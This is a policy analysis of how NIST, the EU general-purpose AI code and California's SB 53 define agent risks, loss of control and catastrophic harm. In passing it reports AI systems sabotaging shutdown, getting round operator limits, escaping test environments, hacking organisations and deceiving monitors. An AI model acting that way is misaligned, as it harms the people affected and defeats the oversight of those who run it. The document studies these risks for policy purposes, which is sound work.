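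The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) asked for guidance on which tools an agent should be able to use and how several agents can work together securely, and for research on resisting prompt injection. Trade groups mainly wanted to keep the guidance voluntary and flexible. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that "overly prescriptive or blanket regulatory approaches" could hold back useful agents without making anyone safer. TechNet, another technology trade group, cited aviation as a model because regulators there had set outcomes rather than designs. The Consumer Technology Association added an economic argument, forecasting $450–650 billion in annual revenue by 2030.

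Industry also raised risks that don't involve attackers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the software group BSA described four threats specific to agents. One was hackers poisoning an agent's memory. The other three were about ordinary behaviour: agents take real actions that need oversight, they move between tools in ways that fixed rules handle badly, and they don't always do the same thing twice.

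The trade groups did not agree on everything either. ACT, which represents app developers, worried that NIST would write guidance with the largest companies in mind and shut out small ones. Wallsten and Lam take the concern seriously but think capture is unlikely for now, because the filers sell very different things, from models to identity checks, and no one firm's preferences could define the framework. That is a good argument against capture by a single company, but a weaker one against capture by an industry with a shared interest, such as the trade groups' nearly unanimous wish to avoid mandates.

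### What the other commenters wanted

The Future of Life Institute agreed with much of the technical advice, including strict limits on permissions and fixed controls outside the model, but disagreed with the trade groups about who should check compliance. Writing for the institute in *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) says that people with no commercial interest in an agent should identify its risks, because self-assessment is insufficient. The institute wanted mandatory incident reports from organisations above a certain size or capability, arguing that organisations have reasons to keep quiet about their failures. It also wanted the authorities to confirm that existing law makes developers and deployers liable for harm, and it asked NIST to treat advanced agents as untrusted until someone verifies that they can be trusted.

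One of Mallah's categories is the "synthetic insider threat", an agent that uses its legitimate access to pursue misaligned objectives. Each step may be permitted, so ordinary defences don't detect the threat. His evidence is mostly experimental. In tests by Palisade Research, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Such tests show that a model can behave this way, but they provide little evidence of how often agents do so when deployed.

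Other commenters also considered risks beyond attacks. *Agent Security RFI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that organisations now have to trust a system's judgement as well as its execution, and that the field lacks mature frameworks for this. *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), from a little-known organisation called The Box Commons, described NIST's framing as "dangerously incomplete" because a technically secure agent can still do catastrophic harm.

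According to Wallsten and Lam, researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%, which today's agents don't reach, and proposed standard ways of testing for it. If the figures refer to tasks completed correctly, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month would fail ten times a month at the lower level and about once every ten months at the higher. This measure would include mistakes that a list of attacks leaves out, such as an agent misreading a column of dates.

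The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* shows how commenters can push against the scope an agency sets. NIST had asked people not to send feedback on the use of agents for cyberattacks, but the foundation recommended a standard system of credentials that would limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to responsible users. It presented this as an answer to NIST's questions about adoption and technical controls.

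Companies and non-profits named many of the same risks. They disagreed much more about whether anyone must report a failure, whether an outsider must look for it, and who pays.

### NIST's own summary

NIST published its account of the comments in May 2026 as NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The abstract reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that security worries are slowing adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. It also lists three roles that commenters saw for government: offering guidance on implementation, helping organisations share information, and promoting standards.

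The agreement about adoption is less informative than it looks, because NIST asserted in its request that security problems could hold adoption back and then asked commenters to what extent they did. NIST asked no matching question of people who thought insecure agents mainly harm the public rather than sales of agents. All three roles in the abstract are forms of help, while the mandatory reports and legal liability that the Future of Life Institute proposed would be duties. NIST has no power to impose duties, though it could recommend them to those who do.

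### The category that Anthropic said was missing

Anthropic (2026), a developer, made the submission that fits worst with a simple story of regulatory capture. It argued that NIST's security frameworks recognise two sources of harm, outsiders who attack an AI system and people who deliberately misuse it, but have no category for an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions, and does harm anyway.

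Anthropic gave three examples of agents pursuing a user's goal in ways the user never meant to authorise. A user asks an agent to delete emails from the past month and from a certain person, meaning only those that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes all that meet either. An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. An agent that isn't allowed into the personnel system works out salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared folders.

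This description also fits the customer deletion better than Mallah's insider does, because the agent that misread the dates had no aim of its own.

Anthropic went through NIST's documents and found that each one excluded such cases for its own reason.

| NIST document | Subject | Why the case falls outside it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 (2025) | Attacks on machine learning | Excludes failures that come from design flaws |
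| AI 800-1 (2025 draft) | Deliberate misuse of models | Excludes accidental harm to public safety |
| AI 600-1 (2024) | Risks of generative AI | The final version dropped the draft's reference to misalignment |
| SP 800-218A (2024) | Secure development | Excludes deployment and operation |
| SP 800-61 (2025) | Responding to security incidents | Concentrates on events "without lawful authority", and all seven examples begin with an attacker |

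Anthropic considers each of these exclusions reasonable on its own, and that seems right, since a guide to attacks doesn't have to cover accidents. The gap appears only when someone reads the documents side by side, and nobody who wrote one of them was responsible for doing that.

AI 600-1 is the exception, because NIST had apparently included the category in a draft. Anthropic quotes the draft and final versions in a footnote. In the April 2024 draft, a risk called Human-AI Configuration included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes" and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. In the final version that July, the same heading covered only people's attitudes to AI, such as treating it as human, avoiding it, relying on it too much or becoming emotionally attached to it.

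Anthropic doesn't say why NIST made the change. The editors may have removed misalignment because it fits poorly under people's attitudes, though that doesn't explain why they didn't give it its own heading. Or someone may have asked them to remove it. The comments NIST received on the April draft might explain the decision. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a deleted phrase is at most evidence that the policy shifted, and doesn't show who shifted it or why.

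One weakness in Anthropic's case is that CAISI already knew about the problem, having included harm from uncompromised models in its January request. Anthropic added the argument that confidentiality, availability and integrity are too narrow a test. The salary example supports this argument well, because the agent read only documents it had permission to read.

The other weak point is the definition of a security incident, which NIST takes from a federal statute. Anthropic discusses the part about events "without lawful authority", but the definition also includes violations of an organisation's security or acceptable use policies. If a firm had a rule against getting round its limits on email, the calendar trick could qualify as an incident. The customer deletion probably still wouldn't, because few security policies cover misread dates.

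Wallsten and Lam report that Microsoft, like Anthropic, told NIST that the official definition doesn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Both large developers were asking a government agency to name a fault in the kind of product they sell.

### What Anthropic might gain

A company can benefit from a new category that it asked for. Anthropic wanted terminology and ways of measuring security, but it opposed "prescriptive technical mandates". It said the new category should be a shared vocabulary, not a bright-line test. A category that imposes no duties places very little burden on developers, and a company with a reputation for safety may gain from having proposed it.

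Anthropic's wording also matters. The company calls the agent "well-functioning" and refers to "a failure where nothing malfunctioned". This is fair as an engineering description, but it could make it harder for a customer who has lost 400 files to argue that the product was defective, particularly if the phrase ended up in a NIST glossary. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, asks for clear liability.

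Anthropic also has features to sell, such as Claude's tendency to ask for clarification. It reports that Claude stops to ask on 16.4% of its turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice as often as in the simplest. If misunderstanding the user became a recognised risk, buyers would have a reason to look for an agent that asks. Anthropic also urged NIST to rely on open standards led by industry, with the government observing or advising. Its main example was the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation.

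Anthropic argues that the damage an agent can do depends mainly on the software and environment around the model. Yet it advises NIST to concentrate on model-level evaluations and definitions, and to have a clear theory of the benefit before setting standards for products. Its reason is that products differ too much and change too fast.

These advantages are real, and they are a reason not to treat the submission as selfless. But they don't make it a case of capture, because Anthropic was asking NIST to add a failure rather than leave one out. Anthropic is also candid about its list of attacks, which it says comes from its own research and red-teaming "rather than observed incidents". Under memory poisoning, it points out that an agent can corrupt its own memory without any attacker, by saving a mistaken inference and treating it as fact from then on. The OWASP and Microsoft entries on memory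 poisoning mainly cover deliberate attacks.

NIST's documents had the gap even though NIST had no product to protect, so professional habit explains it better than commercial interest does, at least in this case. NIST developed its security guidance for software that does what its code specifies, and serious incidents with such software usually involve an attacker.

### What NIST has published since

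In February 2026, while the request was still open, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. Identity has become one of the main subjects of NIST's work. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series, covers how to establish which agent is acting and what it may do. Wallsten and Lam see a commercial risk in this work, because several filers want NIST to build on their designs, and every other firm would have to adapt to the one it chose. Identity systems also do little to prevent the accidents that Anthropic described. In the customer deletion, the right agent used the right permission, so even a perfect identity system would not have stopped it.

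The official vocabulary then changed for a reason unrelated to the comments. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still write "AI", and that developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. NIST now applies the word to systems already in use.

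In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's main cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines an "SI control incident", which is close to the missing category, as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies (including implicit ones), controls or security measures its operator uses to define the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so harm from a prompt injection is classified separately.

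The agencies also compare this with the older definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which an information system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source, and the harm may be quite different from a breach, such as an unauthorised payment. This distinction fairly directly addresses Anthropic's complaint about confidentiality, availability and integrity.

The definition fits some of the examples better than others. The calendar trick clearly counts, because the agent got round a limit that its operator had set. The salary case probably counts too, because keeping an agent out of the personnel system implies that it shouldn't work out salaries. The deleted emails are harder to classify, because the user did ask for a deletion, and whether the extra emails were "uninstructed" depends on how one reads an ambiguous sentence. The firm never told the agent to touch paying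 customers' files, so the customer deletion should count if somebody judges the loss of 400 customers' files "significant". The agencies list severity scores as future work, so for now whoever fills in the form makes that judgement.

The agencies would have needed a name for incidents that no attacker had started even without Anthropic's comment seven months earlier, in March. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

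Those events also shaped whom the guidance is for. It is voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies say it may also apply to those who deploy them, such as a firm whose agent deletes the wrong files. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

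NIST's main taxonomy has meanwhile stayed with attacks. On 9 November the agency released a draft successor to AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which according to NIST (2026) concentrates on attacks on agents and includes a new index of them. Two of its five authors work at NIST, and the others are at Northeastern University, the UK's AI Security Institute and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. Apostol Vassilev, the first author listed, also sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list. Commercial interest is unlikely to explain the focus on attacks, since only one of the five works for a company and the focus is already clear from the title.

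The draft is meant to give other standards a common language, so auditors and buyers may eventually take their terms for agents from it. Anyone who thinks those terms should include "control incident", which NIST defined in October, has until 18 December 2026 to comment.

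## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

NIST can only advise, and its work on agents mostly concerns security. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to law and covers more kinds of harm. General-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots and agents, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most advanced of these models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code specifies which risks to assess and how.

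Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, so the code's list of risks should have been broad if such lists are narrow because companies write them. The first draft's list, in November 2024, was fairly broad and required companies to assess large-scale discrimination, but the final code, in July 2025, dropped that requirement.

### What the Act left open

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, reproduce the Act's definition of systemic risk, which has three parts:

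- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The harm can spread at scale through the chain of firms that build on the models.

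Unlike some American laws, the definition sets no number of deaths or amount of damage.

The risk that a model could teach an amateur to make a nerve agent easily fits the definition of systemic risk. The risk that a model marks down loan applicants from one ethnic group is harder to classify. This discrimination harms a fundamental right and could spread to every bank that uses the model. But a much weaker model could do the same, so it isn't clear that the risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and much of the later argument about discrimination was about this requirement.

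### Who wrote the code

The European Commission's AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests", according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The chairs received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

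Experts drafted the code. Legislators had already set part of its scope by defining systemic risk, and the experts set the rest. Companies do most of the sorting, deciding whether a risk that the code does not specify counts as systemic for their model.

Following the voluntary code counts in a company's favour, but the text warns that it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

### The list from draft to draft

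The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that every company had to treat as systemic. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), open for comment until 15 January 2025, listed five, and the final code lists four.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Required | Required | Required |
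| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of human oversight | Possible cause of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required | Companies must consider it |
| Privacy | Companies may consider it | Companies must consider it | Companies must consider it |
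| Major accidents | Companies may consider them | Companies must consider them | Companies must consider them |

The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the required list of risks to an optional one. This matters more than the change to automated AI research, which lost its own heading but stayed on the required list. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights non-profit, objected to discrimination and privacy being on the optional list.

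Companies had to define an unacceptable level of danger for each required risk, but the move meant they didn't have to do so for optional risks they had not selected. Civil society groups made a related complaint in the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). They feared that a developer could refuse to tell firms building on its model about optional risks it had not selected.

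The final code partly reversed the change. When companies list possible risks, they now have to draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, major accidents, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. Companies therefore have to consider discrimination, but they must assess it fully only if they themselves conclude that it is systemic.

The four risks that every signatory must assess are:

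- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious people to build.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

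The wording of these categories also changed. The first draft's entry on manipulation included large-scale misinformation and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which can happen without anyone intending it. The final version covers only "strategic" distortion, so a model that misleads millions of people by accident no longer falls under a required category. OWASP's voters similarly ranked misinformation lower than the incidents suggested. The entry on chemical and other weapons became broader, as the first two drafts mentioned only attacks, while the final version includes accidents.

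### How companies identify further risks

Beyond the four specified risks, each company has to look for others in three steps:

1. It lists risks that its model could pose under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to take into account serious incidents and near misses, and information from the AI Office. Incident databases and literature reviews are among the other sources the code suggests.
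2. It analyses each risk, including whether the risk meets the three parts of the Act's definition, how quickly the harm could happen, and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic. Those go forward to full assessment, along with the four specified ones.

The developer of the model that marks down loan applicants has to list discrimination at step 1, because non-discrimination is among the code's examples. At step 2, the developer might find that its older, weaker models were just as biased. It could then conclude at step 3 that the bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and stop assessing it under the code. This argument would fail if the developer found that the bias had grown with the model's abilities.

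That second finding is possible. CDT cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against people who used it.

The company has an incentive to identify fewer systemic risks, since each one means more testing. CDT pointed out that under the third draft, outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the company had identified. In the final code, too, outside evaluators test a model for a given systemic risk, so they may never test for a risk that the company ruled out at step 3. The AI Office is the main check, because companies must report to it on how they carried out the process.

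### Where agents fit

The code applies to models, but it indirectly affects agents, which are systems built around models. Companies should consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate a model, and they have to test the model with tools like those it will have when deployed.

The code lists autonomy and tool use among the capabilities that could give rise to a systemic risk, rather than making agents themselves one of the four specified risks. It also lists harmful tendencies, including misalignment with human intent and "lack of performance reliability". This arrangement makes some sense, because an agent's ability to act can worsen several risks, from cyberattacks to loss of control.

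The arrangement leaves out incidents like the hypothetical deletion of 400 customers' files. Both causes of the deletion, an unreliable model and access to a powerful tool, appear in the code. But one firm's lost files have no significant impact on the EU market, so the event isn't systemic, and a code about systemic risk can reasonably exclude it.

Now suppose a popular model misreads the same date format at 20,000 firms in one week. The harm is large and has spread through the chain of firms, and it could well count as a major accident. The developer might still argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because weaker models misread dates too. A critic could reply that no firm would have let a weaker model delete files unsupervised. Both readings are plausible. The Act's definition clearly covers dangers that grow as models become more capable, but it is less clear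 whether it covers mistakes that become rarer while people trust the models with more.

In all three drafts, the chairs noted that models used in agents might require measures of their own. In the first draft, they also classified risks by who or what drives them, with "autonomous AI agent" as one option, but they dropped this classification from the second.

The chairs published a statement with the final version of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, leaving such questions largely to the AI Office. They wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, and guidance in between. They also recommended a foresight unit, because it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow the frontier of AI development. Two years is a long time in this field; Microsoft, for example, added seven categories to its taxonomy of agent failures after 14 months.

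### The legal explanation for the narrowing

In the third draft, quoted by CDT, the drafters justified moving discrimination and privacy to the optional list by describing these risks as "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including EU laws on data protection and online platforms. CDT also inferred that the drafters now read "specific to high-impact capabilities" strictly, to cover only risks that result from the abilities that distinguish the most advanced models.

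The chairs' later statement supports that inference. In it, they describe this requirement as the core of the Act's definition and ask the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models. The chairs had assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk, and they worried that this threshold would soon cover hundreds of models.

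CDT disputed the legal reading. It argued that the definition names fundamental rights, and that one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of risks from these models. It also argued that it would be odd if a code could neglect fundamental rights, since the Act allows the Commission to write its own rules if technical standards neglect them.

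CDT also found gaps in the other laws. Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, and a system can contain a very powerful model without falling into a regulated category. The risk-assessment duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't cover a model developer that runs neither.

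The law may justify the change, but it doesn't explain why the experts read the Act differently than they had four months earlier. The Act's wording was the same in November 2024, when the same 13 people put discrimination on the required list. They may have read it more carefully the second time, as they had warned that the early drafts were rushed and that significant changes were likely.

The timing is also evidence against professional habit as the explanation here, because the group's habits were presumably the same when it wrote the first draft. Habit seemed to explain much of the focus on attackers at OWASP and NIST, and a group led by AI experts such as Bengio, who is well known for his warnings about losing control of AI, might be expected to favour such risks.

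### Whether anyone could measure the risk

Another possible reason is that some risks are hard for a model's developer to measure. The second draft included two practical criteria for choosing the required risks: whether a developer could meaningfully assess the risk, and whether there was "established practice", meaning that a developer, scientist or other body had already shown that at least part of it could be assessed.

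Difficulty of measurement is the weakest of the explanations. Discrimination can be hard to assess at this level, because a developer may not know that a bank is using its model to screen loans, or which applicants the bank turns down. But the drafters kept discrimination on the required list in the same draft that published these criteria, so they evidently thought it met them. The research on dialect also shows that outsiders can measure some kinds of bias in the model itself. And the final code kept loss of control, although the evidence for it in 2025 came mostly from experiments.

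The criterion of established practice could give companies influence without any lobbying. If developers have spent years testing whether their models help with weapons, but very little time testing whether they treat people unfairly, only the weapons risk will look ready for a code. Academics can correct the imbalance, since their work counts too, but they need money and access to the models.

### The complaint about companies' access

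In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused technology companies of weakening the code. Their investigation, based on interviews and lobbying papers, found that the companies had "enjoyed structural advantages", as Euronews (2025) reported. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government also objected to the code.

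The groups' main evidence concerns access. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Civil society groups could often do little more than react with emojis on an online platform, according to a summary of the investigation in CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people outside industry praised the process as inclusive, but found it hard to take part because of its speed and the technical knowledge it required.

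In June the two groups filed a separate complaint with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Euronews (2025) reports that they alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups also said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns.

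EU officials rejected the claim that industry pressure had weakened the code, the newspaper Dawn reported in July. The chairs had disclosed the developers' workshops in the second and third drafts and planned extra workshops for civil society, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. In their final statement, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not attribute either to lobbying.

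Meeting the developers also made practical sense, because they knew how their models worked and a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign it. But that knowledge and the ability to refuse gave them bargaining power that no civil society group had, even if every meeting was proper.

Meta complained about the second draft early in 2025, and in March the third draft removed discrimination from the list of required risks. This order of events fits the campaigners' account, but it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, because the complaint of "regulatory overreach" was about the draft as a whole. A critic would need something more specific, such as a paper in which a company asked the chairs to make the discrimination category optional, and evidence that they agreed for that reason.

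Industry was also divided. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, had criticised the choice of required risks since the first draft. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it repeated the objection and said that companies should be able to focus on more immediate concerns.

Pressure from members of the European Parliament and civil society groups, who protested against the third draft, evidently had some effect too. The final code again required companies to consider discrimination. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, and that model developers had "obtained important concessions" (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

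The best-supported account is that the Act's wording made a narrower list defensible, and that companies with unusually good access had reason to want one. How much that access contributed to the narrower list is still unknown. Minutes of the developers' workshops and the written comments on the second draft would help settle this.

### The committee that writes the standards

The third draft moved discrimination on the grounds that other rules would deal with it, including the AI Act's chapters on AI systems. Much of the detail for those chapters comes from JTC 21, a committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The experts' decision therefore leaves discrimination partly to a committee in which industry is much better represented than civil society.

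Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) examined who sits on the committee. The group said the committee published no list of participants, so these figures are the group's own. Of 143 members, 55% represented companies or consultancies, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society, according to *Big Tech's Influence on EU AI Standards Raises Concerns*. Companies and consultancies therefore had about six members for each one from civil society, though these figures don't show whose arguments prevailed.

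The European Commission defended the process in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). It described transparency as a key principle of standards organisations and said that participants are reminded of their code of conduct at every meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory later complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in these standards.

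The law professor Karen Yeung and the consultant Patricia Shaw both take part in setting AI standards. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they accept that the European system works well for product compatibility and basic health and safety, but consider it poorly suited to fundamental rights. An engineer can specify how hot a plug may get, but deciding how much unequal treatment a hiring system may produce is a political judgement, and the people it affects are mostly absent from the committee.

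The committee went into 2026 under pressure to finish. At a meeting in Copenhagen, it received a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments on drafts, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The dates could still change and depended partly on when supporting international standards would be ready. The postponement of the duties for high-risk systems has since given the committee more time.

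People outside the committee have only one formal opportunity to influence the text, the public enquiry on each draft standard. Anyone from a CEN-CENELEC member country with a stake in the standard may comment, even if they don't belong to a national standards body. A trade union or patients' group could ask for a missing category. But by then the committee has chosen the structure, and the new time limits leave it less time to reconsider it.

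## Catastrophic risk in American law

Independent experts wrote the European code, working from a statute that legislators had already passed. In the United States, developers first wrote safety frameworks for their own models, and California, New York and Illinois then made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. The three states also defined "catastrophic risk", the kind of harm a framework has to address. Their definition covers help with weapons, crimes that a model commits on its own, and models that escape control. It applies only where more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, or where the damage could exceed $1 billion.

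### Frameworks that companies wrote for themselves

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how it evaluates and deals with catastrophic risks from its most advanced models (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Whoever writes the framework also decides which risks it tracks. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework, while in September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

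The two risks overlap substantially, since both concern models that change what people believe or do. Within five months, one leading developer dropped a risk and another adopted a very similar one. Self-interest doesn't explain the difference well, because both companies offer chatbots to huge numbers of people and might prefer to leave the risk out. The changes show how much discretion the companies had, since neither needed a regulator's approval.

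Under California's law, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, but nobody has to agree with the justification. California's list of dangerous conduct includes neither persuasion nor manipulation, so a company can leave both out of its framework without breaking the law. The European code is stricter, because harmful manipulation is one of its four specified risks.

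### The definition in SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk has to meet four conditions:

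- **Source:** it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that arises from a developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model.
- **Severity:** the model would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property.
- **Single incident:** all of that harm would come from one event.
- **Conduct:** the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or evades the control of its developer or user; or, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

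The definition also excludes lawful activities of the federal government, information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this type, and harm from a combination of software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as lost property.

Because of the phrase about human oversight, a cyberattack in which a criminal gang closely directs a model doesn't meet the conduct condition, however much damage it does, unless the model also evades somebody's control. The European code's category for cyberattacks has no such limit.

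The same statute uses a slightly wider definition for whistleblowers. It covers all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, not just those above the computing threshold. An employee may therefore have legal protection for warning the authorities about a smaller model that the company's framework doesn't have to cover.

The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks rather than more immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

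### Three cases under the California wording

Three invented cases show how the conditions work together. In each, the agent runs on a frontier model and its developer could have foreseen the danger.

| Case | Severity | Conduct | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent overcharges 3 million people by $120 each | $360 million, below the threshold | Listed only if it amounts to theft | No |
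| An agent carries out a $1.2 billion cyberattack without human oversight | Above the threshold | Listed | Yes |
| An agent escapes its developer's control but does no damage | None | Listed | No, though it may be evidence of a catastrophic risk |

The agent overcharged 3 million customers by $120 each, but only deaths and serious injuries count under the law's test for harm to people, so the overcharging could qualify only through the financial loss. That loss is $360 million, just over a third of the $1 billion threshold. To pass it, the agent would have to overcharge each customer by more than $333, or take $120 from more than 8.3 million people.

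Even then the case might fail, because a series of wrong bills over several months may not be a single incident, and an honest billing error isn't theft. The statute also covers "theft by false pretense", which could apply to an agent that lied about its prices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of the matching Illinois law, lists fraud as a separate crime, but neither state's law does.

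The crime requirement matters even more when people die. Suppose an agent that manages medication for a chain of hospitals misreads a unit of measurement, and 60 patients die in one night. The deaths exceed the severity threshold, but the agent didn't help with a weapon, and a mistake is neither murder nor assault. Manslaughter, which can cover careless killing, is not on the list. If the agent stayed within its permissions, it didn't evade anyone's control either. Unless a court reads "evading the control" very broadly, the deaths would fall outside the definition. So would the hypothetical deletion of 400 customers' files, even if the files were worth $2 billion.

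This result is odd because the legislature's own findings list both malfunctions and malicious uses as sources of catastrophic risk. One plausible explanation is that the drafters borrowed from criminal law, where the most serious offences usually require intent. If so, lawyers' habits have left much the same gap as security practitioners' habits did at OWASP and NIST, and it need not have been deliberate.

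The cyberattack is the clearest case, but whether it is catastrophic depends on what makes up the $1.2 billion. If $300 million of that is a fall in the victim's share price, only $900 million counts, and the attack is not catastrophic. The developer must report a catastrophic attack to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

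The escape is harder to classify. The list of conduct includes evading control, but nobody was hurt and nothing was lost. However, the definition concerns risks, and an escape may be good evidence that a worse escape is foreseeable. A large developer's framework has to address models that evade oversight inside the company, so the developer may have to assess the danger even before any harm occurs.

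A developer has to report an escape as a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. But the developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An agent that sent false logs to its monitors might meet these conditions, but one that left through a badly configured server without deceiving anyone would not.

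In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) describes how OpenAI models hacked into a German website in May 2026 and turned it into a message board for each other. OpenAI officials reportedly knew about it for weeks before the public did. If nobody was hurt, a duty to report such an event in California would probably depend on whether the models had deceived the company.

### What California took from the companies

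The framework requirement is SB 53's clearest borrowing from industry. The California legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. They must also describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so practices that companies agree on can continue to influence what they are expected to do under the law.

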